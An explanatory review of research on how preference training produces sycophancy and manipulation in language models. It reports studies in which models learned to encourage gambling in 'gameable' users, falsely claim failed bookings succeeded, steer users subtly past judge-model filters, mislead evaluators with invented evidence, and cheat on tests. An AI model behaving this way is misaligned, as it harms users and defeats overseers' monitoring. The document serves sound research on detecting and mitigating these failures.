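The covariance, taken over the base model's answers, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher weights. In the example, the covariance is 0.275 and Z is 1.344, which gives a rise of 20 percentage points. The theorem holds for any measurable behaviour, so A could also stand for length or the use of exclamation marks.

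The size of the change also depends on how often the base model already agrees. With the same gap and pressure, a model that agrees 1% of the time rises only to about 3%, but one that is evenly split rises to 73%. Training therefore increases agreement most on questions where the base model is close to evenly split.

When optimisation pressure is weak, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends only on average scores. It rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap. Under strong pressure, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can reverse the result. For example, every agreeing answer might score 1, while 99 corrections in 100 score 0 and the other scores 3. Agreement would then rise when the pressure, β, is 1 or 2, but fall when β is 3, because the one high-scoring correction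 would have so much weight.

Best-of-N sampling, the method that Chai used, has a similar formula:

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the one in question, so only the ranking of answers matters. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correction, choosing the best of four would raise agreement from 20% to 59%, because the chance that all four candidates are corrections is 0.8^4, or 41%. Normally the two groups' scores overlap. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.20 between the groups' averages would raise agreement to only about 23% with four candidates and 27% with 32.

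### The votes that create the gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to how strongly raters prefer agreement, measured as the log odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, averaged over every such pairing. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the votes exactly and data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward gap. Pairs in which both answers agree with the user, or both correct the user, don't affect it.

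Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without producing a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth loses 99% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the votes overall. Their average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average. A developer who looked only at the vote share would expect sycophancy to rise, but weak optimisation would reduce it.

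Real votes never fit the formula exactly, and Theorem 5 bounds how much this error can reduce the gap. If all the true and predicted vote shares lie between 10% and 90%, each percentage point of average error can reduce the gap by up to 0.11. Once the average error exceeds 1.8 points, a bias of 0.20 may still produce a positive gap, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The statistic measures a preference for agreeing with the user, whatever the user believes. Balancing a dataset between left-wing and right-wing opinions wouldn't remove this preference, since raters could favour agreement with both kinds of user.

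### What public reward models reward

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap arises, using questions from the quiz datasets TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and maths problems from AQuA. They introduced the user's mistake in two ways. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In others the user responded to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

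Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. On most prompts, truthful answers scored higher, so optimisation should have made the policy less sycophantic there.

The researchers checked this by splitting the prompts by the sign of the gap and having a different model answer them with best-of-N sampling. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. Some agreement was expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the gap was measured on answers written to instructions, and it still predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers. The experiment didn't test whether the size of the change matched the formula. In a separate comparison,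 a Llama 3 model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

Tone may account for part of the measured gap. A model told to support the user probably also sounds more encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for sentiment or length. The reward models were also small compared with those that large companies use.

### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the muscle example, subtracting 0.20 makes agreeing answers and corrections score the same. Training then has no reason to favour either group, and agreement stays at 20%. Theorem 6 gives the penalty for any prompt:

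λ = max(0, ln(m₁ / m₀) / β)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) among the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among its corrections. In the example, m₁/m₀ is 2.72, whose natural logarithm is 1, so λ is 1/5. If training without the penalty would already reduce agreement, λ is zero. The right penalty can depend on the optimisation pressure, β. In the case with one outstanding correction in a hundred, it is 0.83 at β = 1 and zero at β = 3.

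The penalty changes the policy that ordinary training would have produced as little as possible while ensuring that it agrees no more often than the base model (Theorem 6). The change is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Many other policies meet the same condition, including the base model itself, which has learned nothing from the ratings. In the example, the penalty halves the probability of every agreeing answer and raises that of every correction by about a third. A clear correction keeps its full advantage over a muddled one, so the model keeps whatever raters taught it about clarity.

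Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This holds agreement steady only on average, so the assistant still becomes more sycophantic about the mistakes raters find most appealing. Suppose the base model agrees 20% of the time on each of two prompts, and the reward gap is 0.40 on the first and zero on the second. At β = 5, a shared penalty of about 0.26 keeps average agreement at 20%, but agreement rises to 33% on the first prompt and falls to 6% on the second.

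Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to score how sycophantic an answer was. They subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward, scaled so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward. Then they asked a model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one, and measured how far the feedback followed the user's opinion. The feedback became more sycophantic when they chose the best of up to 32 answers by the original reward, but less sycophantic when they used the corrected reward.

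Papadatos and Freedman's penalty isn't minimal in Shapira and colleagues' sense. The probe gives negative scores to answers that resist the user, so subtracting the score rewards those answers and can push sycophancy below its starting level. The penalty also doesn't require judging whether the user is right, so it suits feedback on poems better than answers to factual questions. Papadatos and Freedman left its effect on other abilities for later work. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their own penalty in training, so the claim that it preserves the benefits of RLHF rests on their proof.

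### What the developer has to know

The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably. Explicit agreement is easy to detect, but an assistant can also endorse a belief by leaving out objections or helping with a plan based on it. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies that were meant to be neutral as approval.

Suppose the detector in the muscle example misses a quarter of the agreeing answers because they agree only by implication. The base model gives explicit agreement 15% of the time and implicit agreement 5% of the time. With β = 5 and a penalty of 0.20 on explicit agreement, total agreement rises from 20% to 26%. Implicit agreement rises to 12.5%, compared with 10% if there were no penalty. The penalty prevents most of the increase in total agreement, but it also shifts some of the sycophancy into forms the detector misses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judge model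 matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test examples. That is accurate enough to compare models, but training would push the policy towards the kinds of answer that the judge gets wrong.

The developer must also know that the user's belief is false, which is easy to establish for a quiz question but not for a quarrel between flatmates. One of Shapira and colleagues' example prompts is "What is your favorite color?", with blue as the suggested answer, which is hard to call a false belief. Where the developer does know the truth, rewarding accuracy would be an obvious alternative, but the penalty would disturb the rest of the training less.

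If a true belief is mistaken for a false one, the penalty reduces agreement with a user who is right. Suppose the base model agrees with such a user 80% of the time, and the reward model otherwise scores agreement and disagreement equally. A penalty of 0.20 at β = 5 then cuts the rate of agreement to 60%. A reward model that scored true answers higher would offset some of the loss.

Other methods of reducing sycophancy have caused this kind of overcorrection. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that several interventions either made models resist both unsupported pushback and real evidence, or made them yield to both. Resisting pushback and responding to evidence appear to rely on overlapping parts of the network. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a hesitant user suggested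 the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. Models trained only to distrust users tended to reject the suggestion. Models trained to reason about it accepted it 65% to 80% of the time.

Balanced training data offer some protection. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) paired each trivia question with one user who had the right answer and one who had a wrong answer, and rewarded agreement only when the user was right. A model trained on such pairs can't succeed by always disagreeing, but the developer again has to know who is right.

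### Sycophancy that was there already

Even a perfect penalty only stops sycophancy from rising above the level at which preference training began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured that level in three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, such models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers. This table gives the rate of sycophantic answers before and after preference training:

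| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A penalty that held the average rate at its starting level would have had no effect in the other five. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, nearly 12 points, came after preference training, when its developers trained it on tasks with checkable answers.

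These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts that sycophancy rises only where the reward favours agreement, but they weaken the common view that preference training is its main source. Raters may still have contributed indirectly, because larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the example answers used in fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace that influence. They found that the chosen answers in all three models' preference data were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones by a measure based on the models' internal activations.

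Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human ratings with written rules or judgements by other models. But judge models can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge model whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

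To make the assistant less sycophantic than the base model, a developer can set a larger penalty. In the muscle example, raising it from 0.20 to 0.51 would reduce agreement from 20% to 5%. But a larger penalty also does more harm when applied by mistake. For the user who was right, it would cut agreement from 80% to 24%.

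## Simulated users who reward manipulation: filtering with a judge model

Shapira and colleagues' penalty targets one measurable behaviour, agreement with a false belief. Manipulation takes many forms, so a developer might instead use a judge model to filter out harmful conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of such a filter, an early result on small models and simulated users. Filtering reduced harm in some settings, but models trained on the remaining ratings often still learned to encourage harmful behaviour, or to steer people in subtler ways that the judge let through.

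### Training on simulated thumbs

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and another language model, told to judge as the user would, rated its answers from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, left out the rest, and trained the model on these labels with KTO. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings levelled off.

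The conversations began from nearly 130,000 invented situations in four settings. The settings had 28 variants in total, such as gambling and theft in therapy talk, or flights and hotels in booking help.

| Setting | Variants | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | Support for a harmful habit or urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
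| Booking help | 4 | No mention of errors (the booking tool always fails, but the user can't see this) | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | 8 | The user tries something risky and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | 4 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

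Before this training, the model behaved well except in some cases when advising on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters also became harmful. In this setup, KTO can only reinforce answers that the model gives, so small differences between mostly acceptable answers must have been enough to start the change.

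### Targeting two users in a hundred

Users of a therapy chatbot are unlikely to all reward it for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most gave high ratings when the model told them to resist the urge, but the others, whom the paper calls "gameable", gave high ratings for encouragement. The model also received notes describing gameable users as gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour about as often as when gameable users were more common, while behaving well with everyone else.

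The majority can normally outvote a biased minority only if everyone rates the same answer. Suppose 10,000 users each rate one answer. Of these, 200 approve only of encouragement and 9,800 approve only of a warning. A model that treats everyone alike does best by warning them all, which earns 9,800 approvals. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn all 10,000 by encouraging the 200 and warning the rest. The majority's ratings don't discourage it from exploiting the 200, because the majority never sees the answers those users get.

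In a post about the paper, the researchers argue that the number of gameable users in the data probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. In April 2025, 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 10 million people.

In further tests, where half the users were gameable, the model learned to target them even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target those who liked red. It learned this faster than with the original notes, perhaps because describing someone as gullible makes a model more careful. When the two groups differed only in how they replied during the conversation, the model made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of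 conversations with the others.

A small minority would be harder to identify from conversation alone. If a wrong guess loses as much approval as a right one gains, encouraging a user raises expected approval only when that user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the model needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. The 2% result therefore depends on the model having good information about its users, which a memory feature or a very long conversation might provide.

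Averages over all users hide this behaviour. If a model harms all 200 gameable users and nobody else, its overall rate of harm is 2%. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of finding nothing wrong. The model would win an A/B test, because total approval has gone up.

Standard safety tests are even less likely to catch it, since their prompts seldom include the user details that trigger the behaviour. On public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. Even models trained only on gameable users often showed little change.

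Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the training data and developing tests for this problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures manipulation more broadly, through experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on public policy, finance and health. The researchers recorded how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour changed.

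### Safety data and four filters

As one remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed the users' ratings with examples from two public safety datasets, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, which made up as much as 75% of the total. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little in therapy conversations. However, it improved the therapy model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

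The other remedy was a filter. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each conversation and rejected the harmful ones, however highly the user had rated them. The researchers tried four versions:

- The generic filter asked whether the chatbot's responses were harmful or inappropriate.
- The constitution-style filter asked much the same question but gave the judge a long list of principles, on subjects such as honesty, privacy and medical advice.
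- The five-point filter scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected any conversation above 2. That was roughly how harmful the model's therapy conversations were before training.
- The negative-example filter used the generic question, but added rejected conversations to the thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. Combining the five-point score with negative examples didn't combine their benefits.

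In therapy talk and political questions, the judge detected most of the harmful conversations. Those that passed the filter were much milder than the model's average output, yet a model trained on them still learned harmful behaviour. In booking help and advice on actions, the judge often missed subtle nudging, so problematic conversations remained common after filtering.

In booking help, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, which also avoided mentioning the error and earned good ratings. The filter had removed the overt deception from the data but left in subtler steering with its high ratings. This steering may be worse in one respect, because a traveller who decides not to travel may never learn that the booking system was broken, whereas one with a false confirmation will find out at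 the airport. The judge missed the steering even though it had access to the failed booking attempts and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped the judge either, because the model seldom stated bad intentions. Williams and colleagues had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified encouraging harm as good for the user, even when the notes made this absurd. However, the researchers had pressed the model to explain its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it really reaches an answer.

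### How harmless examples can teach harm

The failure in therapy talk is more surprising, because the judge was removing most of the harmful conversations. An example shows how training can still go wrong. Suppose a user who is deep in debt wants to buy an expensive watch, and the model produces five answers. The judge rejects any answer with a harm score above 2. Of the remaining answers, the highest-rated becomes a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated becomes a thumbs-down.

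| Answer | Harm score | User's rating | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against buying the watch | 1.0 | 4 | Thumbs-down |
| Lists reasons for and against | 1.4 | 5 | None |
| Says the user deserves a treat but should check the budget | 1.9 | 7 | Thumbs-up |
| Tells the user to buy it | 3.0 | 8 | Rejected |
| Tells the user to buy it and hide the cost from the family | 4.5 | 9 | Rejected |

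All three remaining answers are acceptable, but the more indulgent ones have higher ratings. The simulated user gave the borderline answer a 7 for the same reason it gave the worst answer a 9, which was a wish for approval. Training on these ratings makes the model more indulgent, and the ratings don't show where the judge's limit is. In the next round, more of the model's answers exceed the limit, and the highest-rated answers that pass are again the ones just below it.

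The judge then has to reject a growing share of answers. If harm scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, it rejects 11% of answers when the average score is 1.5, half when the average is 2, and 98% when it is 2.8. In the therapy experiment, the share of rejected conversations rose during training to almost 100%. Williams and colleagues think the model extrapolated from slightly harmful answers, which did better than harmless ones, to extreme ones. A developer could therefore treat a rising rejection rate as a warning that the filter is failing to contain the bias.

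Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem. With a limit of 1.5, the list of reasons for and against would get the thumbs-up, and advising against the purchase would still get the thumbs-down. The developer has to stop more harmful answers from scoring higher among those that pass. One way is to subtract four rating points for each point of harm above 1. Advising against the purchase would then score 4, and the other two remaining answers would score 3.4 each. Williams and colleagues didn't test a graded penalty, and it wouldn't help with steering that the judge rates as harmless.

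Using rejected conversations as negative examples should also limit the drift, since training would then discourage the two worst answers. In the experiments, however, this wasn't clearly better than discarding the conversations. The borderline answers would still have kept their thumbs-up ratings, and the negative examples could only include behaviour the judge had recognised as harmful.

Filtering has worked better against cheating on programming tasks. *Steering RL Training* tested monitors that flagged solutions in which a model had scored highly by exploiting the test. With a perfectly accurate monitor, removing or penalising the flagged solutions reduced cheating, and the model programmed at least as well as one trained where cheating was impossible. Less accurate monitors could still reduce cheating, but they tended to make the model worse at programming. It is usually easier to tell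 whether a program cheats than whether a chatbot is too encouraging, so there may be fewer borderline cases to reward.

Removing every bad outcome isn't always enough. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal describes collecting solutions from a model whose instructions encouraged cheating and removing those that cheated. After training on the remaining solutions without those instructions, GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated to begin with, cheated less. About half of the explanations left in the data still mentioned the test cases, so the original instructions probably still influenced the filtered data. This differs from the therapy experiment, where biased ratings favoured the borderline answers, but in both cases a filter that judged the end result left something harmful in the data.

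### Human evaluators and persuasive wrong answers

Williams and colleagues had no human raters in their experiments. For evidence about people, they cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether preference training makes wrong answers harder to detect. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer about a passage, and ten students who could program in Python had ten minutes to check each program.

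In one version of the reading task, the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Training with it raised evaluators' approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. Evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. In the programming task, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Evaluators accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards.

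The evaluators hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes for the reading task before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

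In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary preference training caused this. Carroll also co-led the simulated-user experiments. The three found that the training code had cut the passages so short that in about 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage. Training could therefore rarely reward accuracy, but it could still reward a convincing argument.

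Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had also involved some cuts, but the researchers would be surprised if these explained most of its result.

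In a response published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long inputs short is common in training software. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Their human results remain good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to persuade a judge that can't check the source, but are weaker evidence that ordinary preference training produces such a model. The rerun also suggests a remedy, since accuracy improved greatly once the model and its judge could both see the source.

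### Whether the simulated users exaggerate

Williams and colleagues largely chose how strong the bias in their experiments would be. In the overspending variant, they wrote in the instructions for simulating a gameable user's ratings that the user wanted the chatbot to support the decision to overspend. They also told the booking assistant that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. It isn't surprising, then, that the model learned to say what earned good ratings. The experiments can't show how often this would happen in a real product.

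Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic. They reply that their conclusion holds if even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, because the model learned to target 2% of users as readily as a larger group. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation with one such user, who gave positive feedback after getting a model to break its safety rules. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) considers deliberate misuse, in which one user's votes can change a model's behaviour for everyone.

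The reply is less convincing on whether a model would learn to identify these users during training. The simulated gameable users came with revealing notes and had consistent preferences. A real person with a gambling problem might reward encouragement one day and a warning the next, which would make the pattern harder to learn. Williams and colleagues didn't run the experiment on real people because it would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. GPT-4o's flattery arose in a real product, but it was widespread rather than targeted at a few users. Other evidence comes from real Claude users, who sometimes approve of conversations they later regret.

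*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also reports harmful behaviour in models trained to win over an audience, but its audiences were simulated too.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was a weak model by current standards. A stronger one would probably detect more of the steering in booking help and advice on actions. It would make less difference in therapy talk, where GPT-4o-mini already caught most of the harmful conversations and the problem was the ratings of those that passed. Most measurements of harm in the trained models also came from GPT-4o-mini, so the results may understate any harm it was bad at detecting.

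A stricter judge would also discard more ratings that deserved to count. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without a user's feedback. In tests on synthetic data, the revisions made with feedback fixed the user's problem more often, but a judge model preferred the revisions made without it. A judge with that preference could discard ratings that contain information it lacks. Using the judge to reduce the weight of individual comparisons, instead of deleting whole conversations, would lose less of that information.

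The judge was instructed to check whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully, not whether it had manipulated the user. On political questions, only one of the four ideologies led to answers that the researchers expected the judge to reject. A chatbot could therefore flatter users who hold more ordinary opinions and still pass the filter. Conversely, an adult who has thought carefully about an expensive purchase may sincerely want support for it, and a judge that evaluates only the debt and the price could reject that person's rating as harmful.

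## Claude users' ratings: approval now and regret later

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments approved of harmful answers because the researchers had told them to. Anthropic has evidence from real people, who can rate Claude's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users were more likely than usual to approve of conversations in which Claude might have distorted their beliefs or taken over their decisions, but less likely than usual when they showed signs of having acted against their own values. A developer might therefore ask for ratings later, once people know how things turned out. This works well for conversations about a purchase, but less well for those about a quarrel or a conspiracy theory.

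### Conversations that could disempower the user

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about the world are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they did next. The researchers therefore mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. It takes three forms:

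- Distorted beliefs: Claude confirms or invents something false, for example by agreeing that a user's relatives are spying on them.
- Delegated value judgements: the user asks Claude to rule on right and wrong, such as whether a partner is "toxic", and Claude gives a verdict.
- Delegated actions: the user has Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages, and accepts the result with little or no change.

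None of these has to end badly. Patients depend on doctors for information and treatment, which gives doctors the same kind of potential to disempower them, and most patients are better off for it. Someone who asks Claude to draft an apology, sends it and is glad they did hasn't been disempowered.

To find out how common such conversations are, the researchers analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out those with no bearing on the question, such as routine coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It also looked for signs that the potential had been realised, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. These are approximate numbers per 100,000 conversations:

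| Form | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it was realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 76 | 480 | 48 |
| Delegated value judgements | 48 | 530 | None found |
| Delegated actions | 17 | 880 | 18 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Realised cases are probably undercounted, because a user who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

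More than 95% of the judge model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a judge could achieve that while often confusing mild cases with moderate ones. A filter would have to set its cutoff near the boundary between the two, and because these harms are so rare, even a fairly accurate filter would raise many false alarms.

### How users rated them

The approval figures come from a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Rating a conversation shares it with Anthropic, which keeps rated conversations longer than others. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three forms, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

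Approval was well below the baseline when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs, but above it when they had adopted false beliefs.

The way realised cases were identified explains part of this contrast. One sign of a realised action was a statement such as "you made me do stupid things", and someone who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. One sign of a realised false belief was a statement such as "you've opened my eyes", which is a form of approval. People who sent Claude's message and were happy with the result didn't count as realised cases. The data therefore link expressed regret to poor ratings, but don't measure how often people who follow Claude's advice come to regret it. The result for value judgements probably rests on few conversations, since the larger sample contained no realised cases.

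The higher approval of conversations with only the potential for disempowerment doesn't have this problem, but timing may account for some of it. The thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, while disempowerment potential became more common. If potentially disempowering conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would put their approval almost one percentage point above the baseline. Sharma and colleagues found higher approval in every subject area, but they don't report whether it also held within each month.

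Users also choose whether to rate, and Anthropic expects them to rate mostly when a conversation was notably good or bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up after fifty exchanges doesn't show which of them the user liked. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer, either. People who ask an assistant to settle an argument may be easy to please, so they might have approved of that answer too.

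Even a small difference in approval could affect training. Suppose users approve of 84% of potentially disempowering conversations and 80% of others. The difference in log odds is 0.27, about the reward gap produced by a 57/43 split in votes between two responses. A reward model trained on thumbs ratings alone would score the potentially disempowering conversations higher.

Removing all of these conversations would also delete the thumbs-downs from people who regretted their messages, which are among the most informative ratings in the data. Removing only the thumbs-ups would overcorrect. Of 1,000 such conversations with 84% approval, only the 160 with a thumbs-down would remain, and the reward model would learn that helping with personal messages is always bad. Discounting the thumbs-ups is more flexible. If each one counted a quarter as much, the 840 approvals would count as 210, and approval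 would fall to 57%. The developer would still need a reason to choose a quarter.

### What a reward model prefers

Developers combine thumbs ratings with other data, so a finished reward model may not share users' bias. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message, such as a plea to be told what to do, that invited a disempowering answer. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most reliably drew such answers from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus judged which ones supported disempowerment.

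The researchers used best-of-N sampling, choosing each answer from up to 32 candidates. For comparison, they ran one selector that chose a disempowering answer whenever it could and another that always avoided them. The standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much, however many candidates it chose from. It therefore lacked the strong bias towards such answers that the thumbs ratings might suggest.

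Some answers that counted as disempowering look harmless. In one example, a user with a report due at five hadn't eaten by one o'clock, couldn't think straight, and asked Claude to decide what to do. One answer, which told them to stop and eat, counted as disempowering and got a reward model score of 0.84. Another gave the same advice but left the choice to the user, and scored −0.14. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they predict that 73% of raters would prefer the first answer. That preference is hard to call a bias, since the user asked for a decision and got a sensible one.

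Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was noisy. It sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, or to identical advice because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". They therefore think the real effect may be smaller than the measured one. Random errors could also hide a trend. If the judge mislabelled one answer in five, a real rise from 40% to 50% would look like a rise from 44% to 50%. A developer who used this judge to penalise answers might train an assistant to give the same orders and add "you know best".

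### Showing the rater the consequences

Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes instead of momentary satisfaction. Liang and colleagues attempted this with the second of their shopping chatbots, which left far fewer buyers with regrets. Their method, called hindsight simulation, has five steps:

1. The chatbot advises a simulated customer who is choosing between three products. It can see a list of each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them.
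2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have the 8K resolution the customer needed.
4. The customer, now knowing the outcome, compares the service with that of a second shop and picks the better one.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, either through a reward model or directly with DPO.

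Ordinary preference training leaves out the third step, so the customer has to predict the outcome. Liang and colleagues express the difference as two values:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what the world model predicts

Utility here means how well things actually go for the customer. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the customer more optimistic, but this won't raise the hindsight value as long as the world model doesn't take the conversation as input.

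The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. In the experiments, buying a product that lacks the required feature has a utility of −1, and leaving without buying has a utility of 0. Buying a suitable product scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77. Suppose a television lacks the required 8K resolution but would otherwise be the cheapest choice, and the world model wrongly gives it 8K in 20% of simulations. Buying it then appears to be worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.6, so the customer still does better with a chatbot that admits the problem. Lying would score higher only if the simulation were wrong more than half the time.

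A small Llama 2 model trained on immediate ratings left simulated customers with an average utility of −0.71. Training it instead on ratings given after a simulated outcome raised the average to 0.18 when a much larger model simulated the outcomes, and to 0.12 when the small model did.

The human study involved 200 people in ten shopping scenarios, half with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained on hindsight. Average utility was −0.16 with the immediate-ratings chatbot and 0.43 with the hindsight chatbot. People's immediate ratings of the hindsight chatbot correlated with how well they had done, while ratings of the other chatbot showed no significant correlation. Immediate ratings seem to be more informative when the assistant doesn't exaggerate.

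Customers who rate a chatbot after a purchase may still not know what they missed. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot had been trained with partial hindsight, in which customers learn nothing about the products they didn't buy, and it mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought that one, got the adjustable racks, and had no reason to mark the chatbot down. In a second version of the method, oracle hindsight, customers learn about all the products, but real customers seldom get that much information.

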